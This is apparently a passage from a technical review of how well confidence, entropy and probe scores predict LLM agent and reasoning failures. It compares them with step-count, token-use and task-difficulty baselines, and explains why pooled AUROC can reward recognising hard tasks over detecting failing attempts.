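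Eigenscore correlated with answer length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so it may largely be measuring length. Perplexity's correlation with length was 0.84 on Llama but −0.42 on Mistral, so a detector's dependence on length may change sign from one model to another.

These results partly conflict with those of Santilli and colleagues, who found that length ranked last once a language model judged the answers. Length remained competitive in *The Illusion of Progress* under the same kind of judge, because the wrong answers really were longer. Both studies agree that word-overlap measures of correctness favour short answers. *The Illusion of Progress* also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without adding content. With labels based on word overlap, AUROC on one question set rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions.

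Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, found an even stronger effect in medicine. Six models that take images as input answered three kinds of prompt about 856 chest X-rays, for a total of 15,408 outputs. A logistic model that used only the length of the output predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's stated confidence, the type of prompt and the complexity of the X-ray raised this to 0.858. (The paper also gives 0.782 for raw length over all outputs. A logistic model with one input cannot reorder the outputs, so the two figures presumably come from different subsets.)

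Much of that performance comes from the type of prompt. Requests for a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that might explain the image, produced answers averaging 1,876 characters. Yes/no questions about one finding averaged 299 characters and had far lower hallucination rates. Length had an AUROC of 0.789 within the diagnosis prompts, 0.645 within open-ended descriptions, and 0.449, worse than guessing, within the yes/no questions. By contrast, when Wang and Li grouped the X-rays by number of findings, the AUROC was between 0.765 and 0.798 in all four groups.

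In the X-ray study, length affects the outcome as well as the score. An output counts as hallucinated if it contains any error, so a longer report has more statements that could be wrong, just as a longer run has more chances of a high maximum. An agent's task usually has a single outcome, such as whether the hidden tests pass, so extra steps don't automatically add ways to fail. The link between length and failure has to come from how the agent works or from the budget.

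### Repairs and what they lose

Averaging over steps is the simplest fix, but it dilutes a single decisive mistake. A 20-step run with an uncertainty of 0.95 at one step and 0.10 at the other nineteen has a mean of 0.14. A 5-step run with 0.15 at every step has a higher mean, although no step stands out. Taking the maximum instead ranks the 20-step run higher, 0.95 against 0.15. *TRACER* is designed for cases like the 20-step run, where one step is much more uncertain than the rest.

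Published comparisons do not settle which of these matters more. Duan and colleagues also combined their seven baselines by root mean square, which gives high values more weight than a mean does. All seven did worse on the Linux tasks, but six did slightly better on StrategyQA. Zhang and colleagues compared average token confidence over the whole run with the average over the last step alone. The whole run gave the higher AUROC on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (0.649 against 0.614), but the last step gave the higher AUROC on the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam (0.604 against 0.551). Using only the last step keeps the number of steps out of the score but discards all earlier steps. If the budget cuts a run off, the last step may not contain an answer.

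A maximum can be corrected for length without averaging. If the step scores are independent and uniform when nothing is wrong, the maximum $M$ of $n$ steps satisfies $P(M \le x) = x^n$. The quantity $M^n$ is then uniform for every length, so its AUROC in the noise example is 0.50. A maximum of 0.95 becomes 0.77 in a 5-step run and 0.36 in a 20-step run, where a value that high is not unusual. The correction requires knowing how step scores are distributed in normal runs. It also assumes that steps are independent, which is doubtful for an agent stuck on one problem. If neighbouring steps have similar scores, a 20-step run has fewer than 20 independent chances of a high value, and the correction lowers the scores of long runs too much.

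Length normalisation divides a log-probability by the number of tokens or steps, which removes most of its growth with length but not all of the dependence. In the noise example, dividing the log of the product by the number of steps reduces its AUROC from 0.999 to 0.54. The AUROC stays 0.04 above chance because negative log-confidences are skewed. Most are small and a few are very large, so the average over a short run falls below its expected value more often than the average over a long run. Normalisation works less well on real text. In *The Illusion of Progress*, length-normalised entropy still correlated with answer length, at 0.31 on Llama and −0.75 on Mistral. On Mistral it overcorrected, so longer answers tended to look more certain even though wrong answers were usually longer.

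The remaining option is to regress length out, which means fitting a line that predicts the score from length and keeping only the residual, the difference between the actual and predicted scores. A straight line is often the wrong shape. The expected maximum of $n$ independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1 is $n/(n+1)$, which is 0.83 for 5 steps, 0.91 for 10 and 0.95 for 20. A line through the first and last of these gives 0.87 at 10 steps, so runs of that length would look too uncertain by 0.04. A more flexible curve fixes this, but only for the agent, tasks and budget it was fitted on. During a run, the adjustment can use only the step index, because the final length is not yet known.

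Regressing out length also removes the evidence of failure that length carries. In the noise example, a perfect detector would give 1 to every failed run and 0 to every successful one. Since all the failures take 20 steps and all the successes take 5, a line fits these scores exactly, every residual is zero, and the AUROC drops from 1.00 to 0.50. In real data, the lengths of failed and successful runs overlap, so the loss is smaller, but it is greatest for scores that detect looping or repeated repairs.

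## Testing a score against step count, token use and task category

An alternative to regressing length out of a score is to compare the unadjusted score with a predictor built from three easily obtained facts: the run's step count, token use and task category. If the score does not improve on that predictor, an operator can skip computing it.

### Building the baselines

The simplest baseline is a logistic regression on the step index $t$:

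$$\hat P(Y=1 \mid t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bt)}}$$

Each step of each training run is one row of data, with the step index $t$ as input and the run's final outcome as label. When failing runs are longer, $b$ is negative and the predicted chance of success falls as the run goes on. Lin and colleagues also gave the regression $t/B$, the share of the step budget $B$ already used. This adds no information beyond $t$ when all runs have the same budget, but it would matter if some tasks had larger budgets than others.

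The regression keeps the order of the step index, so one can calculate its AUROC by hand. The 300 HotpotQA runs contain 954 steps, 597 from successful runs and 357 from failed ones. Treating a lower index as safer gives an AUROC of 0.566 over all these steps. Lin and colleagues report 0.562 for the regression, which they fitted on each half of the runs and scored on the other. This baseline cannot rank the runs at any single step, because they all share the same index. It separates successes from failures only because runs that last longer succeed less often. Of all 300 runs, 65.7% succeeded, but only 34.5% of the 55 that reached the fourth step did.

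The logistic curve assumes a steady decline, but the success rate in these runs is flat over the first three steps and then drops by half. A lookup table with one success rate per step index reaches 0.583, though that figure is inflated because the table was scored on the same runs used to build it. The choice of curve matters little here but could matter more on longer tasks.

Step counts need a separate fit for each agent. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, SWE-agent's runs usually took two to three times as many steps as OpenHands's. A single regression over both agents would tend to rate SWE-agent's runs as riskier simply because they have more steps.

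The second baseline adds the number of tokens used so far, usually as a logarithm because token counts vary widely. In *EvoCode-Bench*, agents wrote more in failing attempts than in passing ones at the same round, so token counts can add information that the step index lacks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues built a baseline from the token position, its logarithm and the number of turns, using ten attempts by the open model Laguna-XS.2 at each of 500 SWE-bench tasks. They compared it with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. After one, three, five and ten turns, the baseline's pooled AUROC was higher than that of the best probe on 2,048 activations by 0.071, 0.093, 0.055 and 0.029, respectively.

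All runs have taken the same number of turns at each of those points, so the baseline's advantage must come from token counts. After one turn, most of the tokens are the prompt, including the bug report, so the baseline probably distinguishes tasks by the length of their descriptions. Its AUROC between attempts at the same task was 0.502 to 0.503, which is consistent with this explanation.

For the third baseline, one looks up the success rate of the task's category. ALFWorld shows how powerful this can be. Recall that Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 96.7% of runs on the easiest type of chore and 13.5% on the hardest. Suppose it makes 1,000 runs of each. The lookup gives 0.967 to every easy run and 0.135 to every hard one. There are 1,102 successes and 898 failures, which form 989,596 pairs:

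- In 836,455 pairs the success is on the easy type and the failure on the hard type, so the lookup ranks them correctly.
- In 4,455 pairs it is the other way round.
- In the remaining 148,686 pairs both runs are of the same type and tie.

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{836{,}455 + \tfrac12 \times 148{,}686}{989{,}596} \approx 0.92$$

The lookup also has a Brier score of 0.074, against 0.247 for a constant forecast, though it uses no information about the run. These are the two extreme task types, so a lookup over all of ALFWorld would probably perform worse.

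Real benchmarks give similar results. LiveClawBench has 134 tasks in ten domains, and its creators assigned them to three difficulty tiers independently of the outcomes studied here. Seventeen models failed 31%, 71% and 96% of their runs in the three tiers. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that tier and domain alone gave a pooled AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.732 to 0.752 for predictors that used the opening turns of the run. Adding the identity of the acting model to tier and domain raised the AUROC only to 0.845.

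All of these baselines should be fitted on one set of tasks and scored on another. If attempts at the same task appear in both sets, a predictor can memorise how that task tends to turn out, and finer categories make this easier. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues kept all runs at a task on the same side of the split. Lin and colleagues split their ALFWorld data by run, so attempts at one game could fall on both sides. This hardly matters for a regression on the step index, which cannot identify the game, but it would matter for a category lookup or a larger trained predictor.

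Fitting takes few labelled runs. On HotpotQA, after fitting on only 25 runs, both the step-index regression and a recalibrated version of the agent's stated confidence had a lower ECE than the raw confidence in about three-quarters of resamples. After 200 runs, they almost always did. More labels did not improve ranking, and the step index's AUROC stayed near 0.56 regardless of the number of runs.

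### Facts known only after the run

A causal baseline uses only what an operator would know at the moment of prediction. It can include the step index, the budget, the tokens used so far and the task category, but not the realised length. To measure the effect of including realised length, Lin and colleagues built a post-hoc baseline for HotpotQA from the realised length $T$ and the fraction of the run completed, $t/T$. The AUROC rose from 0.562 to 0.645 and the Brier score fell from 0.228 to 0.204.

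A live monitor could not achieve this improvement, because it would not have a run's final length in advance. Six-step runs rarely succeeded, so giving the baseline that length at step 1 reveals much of the outcome. Comparing the agent's own confidence with this post-hoc baseline makes the confidence look worse than it is.

In ALFWorld, where failing runs tend to use up the budget, the leak is almost complete. For Qwen3.5-9B, replacing the causal baseline with the post-hoc one lowered the Brier score from 0.168 to about 0.003. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same change raised the AUROC from 0.768 to about 0.985.

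Realised length can also leak into a score through the choice of when to compute it. Many studies score a run at a fraction of its length, such as 25% or 50%, but nobody can locate that point until the run ends. At the 25% mark, a 12-step run is at step 3 and a 40-step run is at step 10, so the step index reveals the final length. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the effect on Automata, a published monitor that reduces a run to a sequence of states and classifies the result. Its AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% mark, but 0.566 at a fixed turn that gave it about as much of each run. Final length alone had an AUROC of 0.614.

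Li and colleagues also scored web-research runs at fractions of their final length, and kept only runs of at least 11 steps. They concluded that no signal averaged above 0.60 at the halfway point. Leaked length doesn't undermine this conclusion, because it would normally make early prediction look easier. An operator still couldn't follow their curve during a run, because the final length isn't known until the run ends.

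A score that is available only at the end of a run should be compared with a post-hoc baseline. Such scores include confidence stated at the last step, agreement between several finished answers, and the outputs of predictors that use the whole run. By the time operators have these scores, they also know the run's length and whether it hit its budget. Li and colleagues' AUROC of 0.85 for last-step confidence should therefore be compared with a baseline that uses both facts. Runs that the budget cut off without an answer are best left out of that test, since they are already known to have failed.

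### Stated confidence against the step index

At every step, the agents in Lin and colleagues' experiments reported their confidence in the current action and their estimate of the chance that the whole run would succeed. The researchers scored the raw success estimate, the same estimate after isotonic recalibration, and the running product of the action confidences. Recalibration makes the comparison with the step-index regression fairer, because the regression is fitted to labelled runs and the raw estimate is not. Each step counts as one prediction.

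| Test bed and agent | Score | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | Stated chance of success | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | Same, recalibrated | 0.028 | 0.229 | 0.588 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | Product of step confidences | 0.084 | 0.226 | 0.630 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | Step index | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | Stated chance of success | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
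| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | Same, recalibrated | 0.008 | 0.196 | 0.549 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | Product of step confidences | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.732 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | Step index | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | Stated chance of success | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | Same, recalibrated | <0.001 | 0.098 | 0.498 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | Product of step confidences | 0.093 | 0.109 | 0.662 |
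| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | Step index | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.768 |

On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B's stated chance of success ranked runs slightly better than the step index did but gave worse probabilities. Individually, the 95% intervals for the differences in AUROC (+0.045, from 0.002 to 0.112) and Brier score (+0.020, from 0.004 to 0.034) exclude zero. But the researchers made twelve comparisons, some of which would exclude zero by chance. Neither difference remained significant after Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. The intervals are too wide to rule out a modest advantage either way. Recalibration removed the gap in ECE and left no detectable difference on any measure.

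The running product did better, and its 0.085 lead in AUROC over the step index remained after the correction. But neither score gave useful probabilities. A constant forecast of 0.626, the share of steps that belong to successful runs, would have a Brier score of 0.234. The product and the step index each beat that by less than 0.01, and the raw stated chance did worse.

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same 300 questions with the same prompts and budget. Its runs were uniformly short, and the step index had an AUROC of 0.495, no better than guessing. The stated chance of success and the running product both ranked runs better, and the differences remained significant after correction for the six comparisons. Both were much worse than the baseline as probabilities, with ECEs more than 0.2 higher and Brier scores 0.054 and 0.053 higher. The stated chance had an ECE of 0.248, about twice that of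 the weaker Qwen2.5-32B on the same questions. Gemini's confidence could therefore help a developer pick out its riskiest answers, but a regression whose output hardly varied between runs would give a better probability.

On ALFWorld, the step index beat the stated chance of success on all three measures for both models, and every difference remained significant after correction. For Qwen3.5-9B, the stated chance had an ECE 0.190 higher and a Brier score 0.130 higher than the step index, and its AUROC of 0.533 was barely better than random. After recalibration, it was as well calibrated as the step index but still ranked runs worse and had a higher Brier score. The running product was the only score that ranked runs about as well as the step index, and only for Qwen3.5-9B. For Llama, its AUROC was 0.099 lower than the step index's, with an interval from 0.042 to 0.151.

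Whether stated confidence beats a step count therefore depends on the task and the model. The spread of run lengths probably explains much of the pattern, because the step index does well where failures run to the limit but gives little information where all runs take two or three steps. These experiments cannot separate the causes, because the test beds differ in model and sampling temperature as well as task. Only Gemini and Qwen2.5-32B were tested on the same questions, and the result still differed between them. A comparison with one agent on one benchmark is poor evidence about another deployment.

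Lin and colleagues also did not test the more elaborate scores. They left out *SAUP* and Duan and colleagues' propagation method, which need extra samples or trained weights that these runs do not supply. They excluded Zhang and colleagues' trained predictor because they would have been testing their own reconstruction of it. Those scores could do better against a step count than stated confidence did, but the published numbers are not enough to tell.

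### Confidence trained on outcomes

An untrained agent's confidence might lose to such simple baselines because the agent was never taught what the number should mean. Hathidara tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to forecast the outcome of the whole run. The untrained model first played each game once in ALFWorld, TextWorld and WebShop. Hathidara split the recordings into rows, each containing the history up to one point, the agent's next action and the run's eventual outcome. The training sets had 943 to 1,068 rows per environment.

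Training used GRPO (group-relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning. The model generates several responses to the same prompt, eight in this case, and training moves it towards those with above-average rewards. The reward for a response was

$$r = 0.5\,a + 0.2\,e + 0.3\,\bigl[1-(c-Y)^2\bigr],$$

where $a$ is 1 if the response chose the recorded action, $e$ is 1 if the confidence was in the required format, $c$ is the stated confidence and $Y$ is the outcome. The last term is the Brier score turned into a reward. At a moment from a failed run, a confidence of 90% earns 0.057 from this term and a confidence of 10% earns 0.297. As with any Brier score, stating the true chance of success earns the most on average.

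This offline method is simple and takes little compute, but the model never acts on its own choices. Half the reward is for matching the untrained agent's action, whether or not that action was sensible. All eight responses at a given moment share one recorded outcome, so training never compares a successful attempt at a game with a failed attempt at the same game. Hathidara scored the resulting confidences on held-out recordings of the untrained agent.

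For comparison, Hathidara fitted a linear regression that predicted success from the step's depth in the run and the log of the number of tokens the agent output at that step. The table gives AUROCs for this baseline and for the confidences, before and after regressing out depth and length. It also includes the untrained model's token entropy, negated so that higher means safer.

| Score | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
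|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained confidence | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Trained confidence | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Depth plus output length | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Untrained confidence, depth and length removed | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.509 |
| Trained confidence, depth and length removed | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |
| Untrained token entropy | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.806 |
| Untrained token entropy, depth and length removed | 0.707 | 0.586 | 0.810 |

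Training helped a great deal, but the baseline still scored higher everywhere except WebShop, and that exception is fragile. It depends on 18 to 23 successes, and the 95% interval for the trained confidence, 0.773 to 0.910, includes the baseline's 0.799. That baseline score uses the trained model's output lengths. With the untrained model's output lengths, the baseline reaches 0.858, slightly above the trained confidence. Hathidara also notes that the intervals are too narrow, because they come from resampling individual steps even though all steps in a run share one outcome.

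Some of what the model learned does not come from depth or length. With both removed, the trained confidence stays well above chance everywhere, while the untrained confidence falls to about 0.5. The ALFWorld figures of 0.681 and 0.626 come from different points in training. After 150 training steps, the raw AUROC was 0.689, and 0.626 remained with depth and length removed. After 200 steps, only 0.534 remained, the same as before any training. After 300 steps, the raw AUROC was 0.681, and 0.633 remained. The part of the signal that does not depend on length is less stable than the total.

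Trained confidence did not consistently beat the token entropy of the untrained model, which requires no extra training. On ALFWorld, the untrained model's entropy did better both before and after the removal of depth and length. On WebShop the two were equal after removal, and trained confidence was clearly ahead only on TextWorld. Hathidara says that training reverses the order, and this is true when both signals come from the trained model. But this is partly because training damaged the entropy signal, whose AUROC fell to 0.399 on TextWorld and 0.430 on WebShop as the model grew more certain of all its outputs. For a developer choosing between the two, the useful comparison is trained confidence against the untrained model's entropy.

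The model does seem to have learned from the reward for accurate confidence. In a separate WebShop experiment, six different ways of rewarding confidence gave AUROCs from 0.820 to 0.882, while training on the task reward alone gave 0.559. It is harder to say what the model learned, because each game has only one recorded run. A confidence score that reflected how easy each game was would pass every test in the table, including the one that removes depth and length.

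### Measuring what a score adds

The comparisons so far test a score against a baseline, but an operator can use both. A score that performs worse than the baseline may still be useful alongside it.

Take the earlier example of 100 short runs, of which 80 succeed, and 100 long runs, of which 20 succeed. Length alone has an AUROC of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.16. Now add a warning flag that goes up in 60% of failed runs and 20% of successful ones, whatever their length. By itself the flag has an AUROC of 0.70, so it loses to length. Together they sort the runs into four groups:

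| Group | Runs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no flag | 72 | 64 | 89% |
| Short, flag | 28 | 16 | 57% |
| Long, no flag | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| Long, flag | 52 | 4 | 8% |

The combined AUROC is 0.86 and the Brier score is 0.14, so the flag adds information. A score that assigns 0.8 to short runs and 0.2 to long ones ties with length alone and adds nothing to it. A test of score against baseline would therefore favour the useless score over the useful flag. Lin and colleagues' paired differences all compare a score against a baseline, which limits what one can conclude from them. For Qwen3.5-9B in ALFWorld, the running product and the step index were indistinguishable at ranking, but they could carry the same information or different information that is equally useful.

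The test of added value compares two fitted models, one with the baseline's inputs and one with the same inputs plus the score:

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y=1) = a + bt + k_{\text{category}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{logit}\,P(Y=1) = a + bt + k_{\text{category}} + \gamma s$$

Here $k_{\text{category}}$ is a constant for each kind of task and $s$ is the score. The quantity of interest is the improvement from the first model to the second on tasks that neither has seen. To put an interval around it, one repeats the whole procedure on resampled data:

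1. Draw tasks at random with replacement, as many as there are in the data, and take all the runs of each task drawn.
2. Split the drawn tasks into folds, keeping copies of the same task together.
3. Fit both models on some folds and score both on the rest, using the same runs for each.
4. Record the difference in AUROC, Brier score and log loss (the average negative log of the probability given to what actually happened).

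The middle 95% of the differences from a few thousand repetitions forms the interval. If the whole interval lies on the side of zero that favors the score, the score adds information beyond step count, token use and task category.

Runs at one task share its difficulty, and steps within one run share its outcome, so treating them as independent would make the data look larger than they are. Lin and colleagues therefore resampled whole games in ALFWorld, which leaves 134 units instead of 512 runs or about 17,000 steps. Pairing matters because both models are evaluated on the same games in each draw, so the effect of drawing many easy games largely cancels out when the models are compared.

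Refitting is the step researchers most often skip, since it is quicker to resample predictions from a model fitted once. Lin and colleagues tried both methods on HotpotQA. For the ECE of the step-index baseline, the quick method gave an interval from 0.038 to 0.083, while refitting in every repetition gave 0.025 to 0.127, more than twice as wide. With the quick method, the results showed that the baseline was better calibrated than stated confidence and showed no difference in ranking. With refitting, the interval for the calibration difference included zero, and a difference in ranking appeared but was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

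Refitting on each resample slightly weakens the fitted model, because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct runs. This is why the difference in AUROC between stated confidence and the step index averaged 0.045 over the resamples, although subtracting the two values in the table gives 0.029. A report should give both numbers and label each one.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues made this kind of comparison on 6,727 LiveClawBench runs. Their baseline used the same model's success rate on its other attempts at the same task, which made it stronger than a category lookup.

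| Inputs | Pooled AUROC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on other attempts | 0.894 | 0.103 | 0.350 |
| Current run only | 0.726 | 0.211 | 0.606 |
| Both | 0.923 | 0.103 | 0.340 |

The current run alone has an AUROC 0.168 below the baseline's, but adding it to the baseline raises the AUROC by 0.029 and improves the log loss by 0.010. The Brier score gets slightly worse, by 0.0007 before rounding. The run therefore contains some information that the task's history lacks, which a direct comparison would miss. That information is enough to reorder some pairs but too little to improve the probabilities much. These figures use the complete run, so an operator who had to decide after the first few turns could expect a smaller gain.

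## How a pooled AUROC rewards recognising hard tasks

On LiveClawBench, scoring each run by the success rate of other attempts at the same task gave an AUROC of 0.894, although that score uses no information about the run itself. Pooled AUROC compares successes with failures across all tasks, so nearly all of the pairs it compares come from different tasks. A score that tracks task difficulty ranks most of those pairs correctly without detecting anything that went wrong in an attempt.

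### Splitting the pairs

Each pair of a success and a failure comes either from one task or from two different tasks. Let $\lambda$ be the share that come from one task. AUROC is an average over pairs, so the pooled figure is a weighted average of the two kinds:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

If task $u$ has $S_u$ successes and $F_u$ failures, then

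$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_u S_u F_u}{\left(\sum_u S_u\right)\left(\sum_u F_u\right)}.$$

Suppose an agent solves an easy task in nine of ten attempts and a hard task in one of ten. A score that depends only on the task assigns 0.9 to every easy attempt and 0.1 to every hard one. The ten successes and ten failures form 100 pairs of one success and one failure.

| Success on | Failure on | Pairs | Result for the score that names the task |
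|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Hard task | 81 | Correct |
| Hard task | Easy task | 1 | Wrong |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 | Tie |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 | Tie |

In 18 of the 100 pairs, both attempts are at the same task, so $\lambda$ is 0.18. The score that only identifies the task has a within-task AUROC of 0.50, a between-task AUROC of 81/82 and a pooled AUROC of 0.90. A score that detects how each attempt is going and ranks 70% of pairs correctly, both within and between tasks, has a pooled AUROC of 0.70. Anyone choosing by pooled AUROC would pick the first score, which is useless for deciding which of a task's ten attempts to stop. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found these success counts, nine of ten and one of ten, for two SWE-bench tasks from Django, a Python web framework.

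Pooling can also hide how well a score ranks attempts within a task. Suppose a score ranks attempts perfectly within each task but gives every attempt at the hard task a higher confidence than any attempt at the easy one. It ranks all 18 same-task pairs correctly but only one of the 82 cross-task pairs, so its pooled AUROC is 0.19.

Adding attempts does not make the pooled figure more sensitive to what happens within a task. With $T$ tasks and the same number of attempts at each, the formula for $\lambda$ reduces to

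$$\lambda = \frac{1}{T}\left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}(r_u)}{\bar r(1-\bar r)}\right),$$

where $r_u$ is the observed success rate on task $u$ and $\bar r$ is the average rate. The share can therefore never exceed $1/T$, which is 0.2% for a benchmark of 500 tasks. With one attempt per task, every $r_u$ is 0 or 1, the variance equals $\bar r(1-\bar r)$, and $\lambda$ is exactly 0. Every comparison is then between different tasks. A high AUROC could come from difficulty, from the attempt or from both, and the number alone cannot show which.

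Medical statisticians met this problem earlier, with patients grouped by hospital rather than attempts grouped by task. *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data* (van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2014) separates comparisons of patients in the same cluster from comparisons across clusters. It argues that the within-cluster comparisons matter most when a model supports decisions inside a cluster, such as whom to treat at one hospital.

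When a data set mixes several agents, a score can also achieve a higher AUROC by recognising the stronger ones. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), which tried to estimate difficulty before any agent attempted the task, warns that AUROC conflates agent ability with task difficulty and can stay high even when the difficulty estimates are degenerate. On LiveClawBench, however, the identity of the acting model alone reached an AUROC of only 0.568, compared with 0.826 for difficulty tier and domain.

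### Pooled and within-task results for agents

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured $\lambda$ on real runs they had collected, in which the same model had attempted the same task several times. Same-task pairs made up at most 0.068% of all pairs in any of their main collections. In the largest collection, 80,036 SWE-agent runs by three Llama 3 models, they made up 0.025%. If a monitor went from random guessing to perfect ranking on those same-task pairs and did not change on any other pairs, its pooled AUROC would rise by about 0.0001.

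The researchers trained predictors on the opening turns of these runs, using features such as message lengths, error messages and repetition. The last row of the table shows a predictor whose only input is how often the model failed the task.

| Turns seen | Runs | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79,929 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 77,951 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 63,657 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
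| 20 | 35,554 | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| None; task's failure rate | 80,036 | 0.945 | 0.500 |

After five turns, the pooled AUROC is 0.686, but the monitor is right only 54% of the time when comparing two attempts at the same task. The pooled figure could therefore lead a developer to overestimate how useful the monitor is. The within-task figure rises with more turns, but fewer than half of the runs lasted 20 turns, so the rows cover different sets of runs.

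A second collection, SWE-rebench, has 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B on 6,306 coding tasks. The pooled AUROC there stayed between 0.660 and 0.672 from two turns to twenty, while the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.494 and 0.501. These features of the first twenty turns therefore did not help to identify which attempts at a task would fail. The choice of features does not seem to explain the difference from the SWE-agent runs, because the SWE-agent curve moved by at most 0.035 when the researchers repeated it with SWE-rebench's eight features.

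A task's failure rate is a demanding comparison because an operator has it only after other attempts. A predictor that used only the text of the bug report and the name of the repository, both available before any attempt, reached a pooled AUROC of only 0.598 on the SWE-agent runs and 0.616 on SWE-rebench. The 0.945 therefore indicates how much pooled AUROC task difficulty could produce, but it does not prove that a particular monitor's score comes from difficulty. The within-task column is the direct evidence on that.

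### The same test on reasoning traces

Bulut ran the most detailed test of this kind, on written reasoning about mathematics and science. Earlier studies had used probes to predict whether an answer would be correct, and reported AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.95. Bulut's predictor scored each answer by the pass rate of the other answers to the same problem, without reading the reasoning. On 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to 91,573 problems, its AUROC was 0.873, within the range reported for the probes. For 92% of these problems there was only one other answer, so the pass rate was either 0 or 1. On 64 graduate-level science questions, with 256 answers to each by Llama-3.3-70B, the same method reached 0.917.

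Bulut then rebuilt one of the published probes on a data set that allowed a within-problem test. It had 128 mathematics problems, each answered 256 times by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller reasoning model. The probe read the model's internal states after only four tokens of the answer, and its pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. The within-problem test used all 5,632 answers to the 22 problems with enough successes and failures. There the same probe scored 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527). It was indistinguishable from chance at all ten points Bulut tested, from 4 tokens to 512.

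The pooled AUROC also fell, reaching 0.586 by the sixteenth token. Bulut's explanation is that the model's internal states still reflect the question during the first few tokens, but less so as the model writes.

A probe trained on pooled answers may learn difficulty because it is easiest to learn, and overlook a weaker signal about the attempt. To check this, Bulut subtracted each problem's average internal state, which removes what its answers have in common, and retrained the probe. Within-problem AUROC was 0.490 at four tokens and 0.556 at 32 tokens (interval 0.522 to 0.588), then stayed between 0.52 and 0.54. The internal states therefore contain some information about the attempt, but only a little on average.

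Separate probes for each of the 22 problems found the signal in three of them, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92 at four tokens. Those three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, failed answers were a quarter to a sixth as long as correct ones, because the model sometimes answered without reasoning first. Even with difficulty fixed, much of the signal was a difference in length.

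Within-problem evaluation needs repeated attempts. When a data set has only one attempt per task, one can instead build a baseline from the question alone and measure how much the attempt adds. Bulut did this for 89 mathematics problems, using one long attempt per problem from each of the models in the budget experiment, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B. The baseline used the model's identity, the official difficulty level, the topic, and simple counts such as the length of the problem. Bulut then added fifteen summaries of the attempt's first 512 tokens, including entropy and changes in the model's internal states. Bulut fixed the procedure in advance and used the 17 test problems only once.

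The baseline had an AUROC of 0.83, and adding the early signals raised it by 0.026, with an interval from −0.054 to +0.167. On a second outcome, whether the model could solve the problem from scratch within 4,096 tokens, the added signals lowered the AUROC by 0.090, again with an interval that included zero. The two results come from 33 and 25 test cases. Bulut acknowledges that the data are compatible with no benefit and also with a fairly large one. The baseline ranked Gemma's 16 test cases perfectly, so the added signals could not improve on it, but for Ministral its AUROC was only 0.69.

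These results come from continuous text with no tools or environment. An agent's history also contains failed searches, error messages and test results, which may reveal more about how an attempt is going than the opening tokens of a solution do. Bulut's findings are therefore strong evidence about what pooled AUROC can hide, but weaker evidence about how much an agent's history reveals about its progress.

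### Token certainty

Token probabilities measured over complete answers show the same gap. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran five open reasoning models on two sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions. One of their four certainty measures is the logit gap, the difference in log-probability between the most likely next token and the twentieth most likely. They averaged it over each answer and computed AUROC separately for pairs of answers to the same question and pairs of answers to different questions.

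| Model | Same question | Different questions | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.633 | 0.869 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.642 | 0.848 | 0.846 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.619 | 0.839 | 0.836 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.498 | 0.766 | 0.763 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.526 | 0.686 | 0.684 |
| Average | 0.583 | 0.801 | 0.799 |

On average, 99.05% of the pairs came from different questions, so the pooled column nearly matches the column before it. Certainty looks considerably more useful for Gemma 4-26B than for GPT-OSS-20B when measured by pooled AUROC. But it is near chance for both models at choosing between two answers to the same question, and slightly worse for Gemma.

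The gap appeared in all 60 combinations of model, question set and certainty measure, and its 95% interval excluded zero in 47 of them. The size of the gap depends on the measure. Averaged over models, negative entropy and the log-probability of the top token had same-question AUROCs of only 0.509 and 0.507, so using either to choose among candidate answers would be little better than picking at random.

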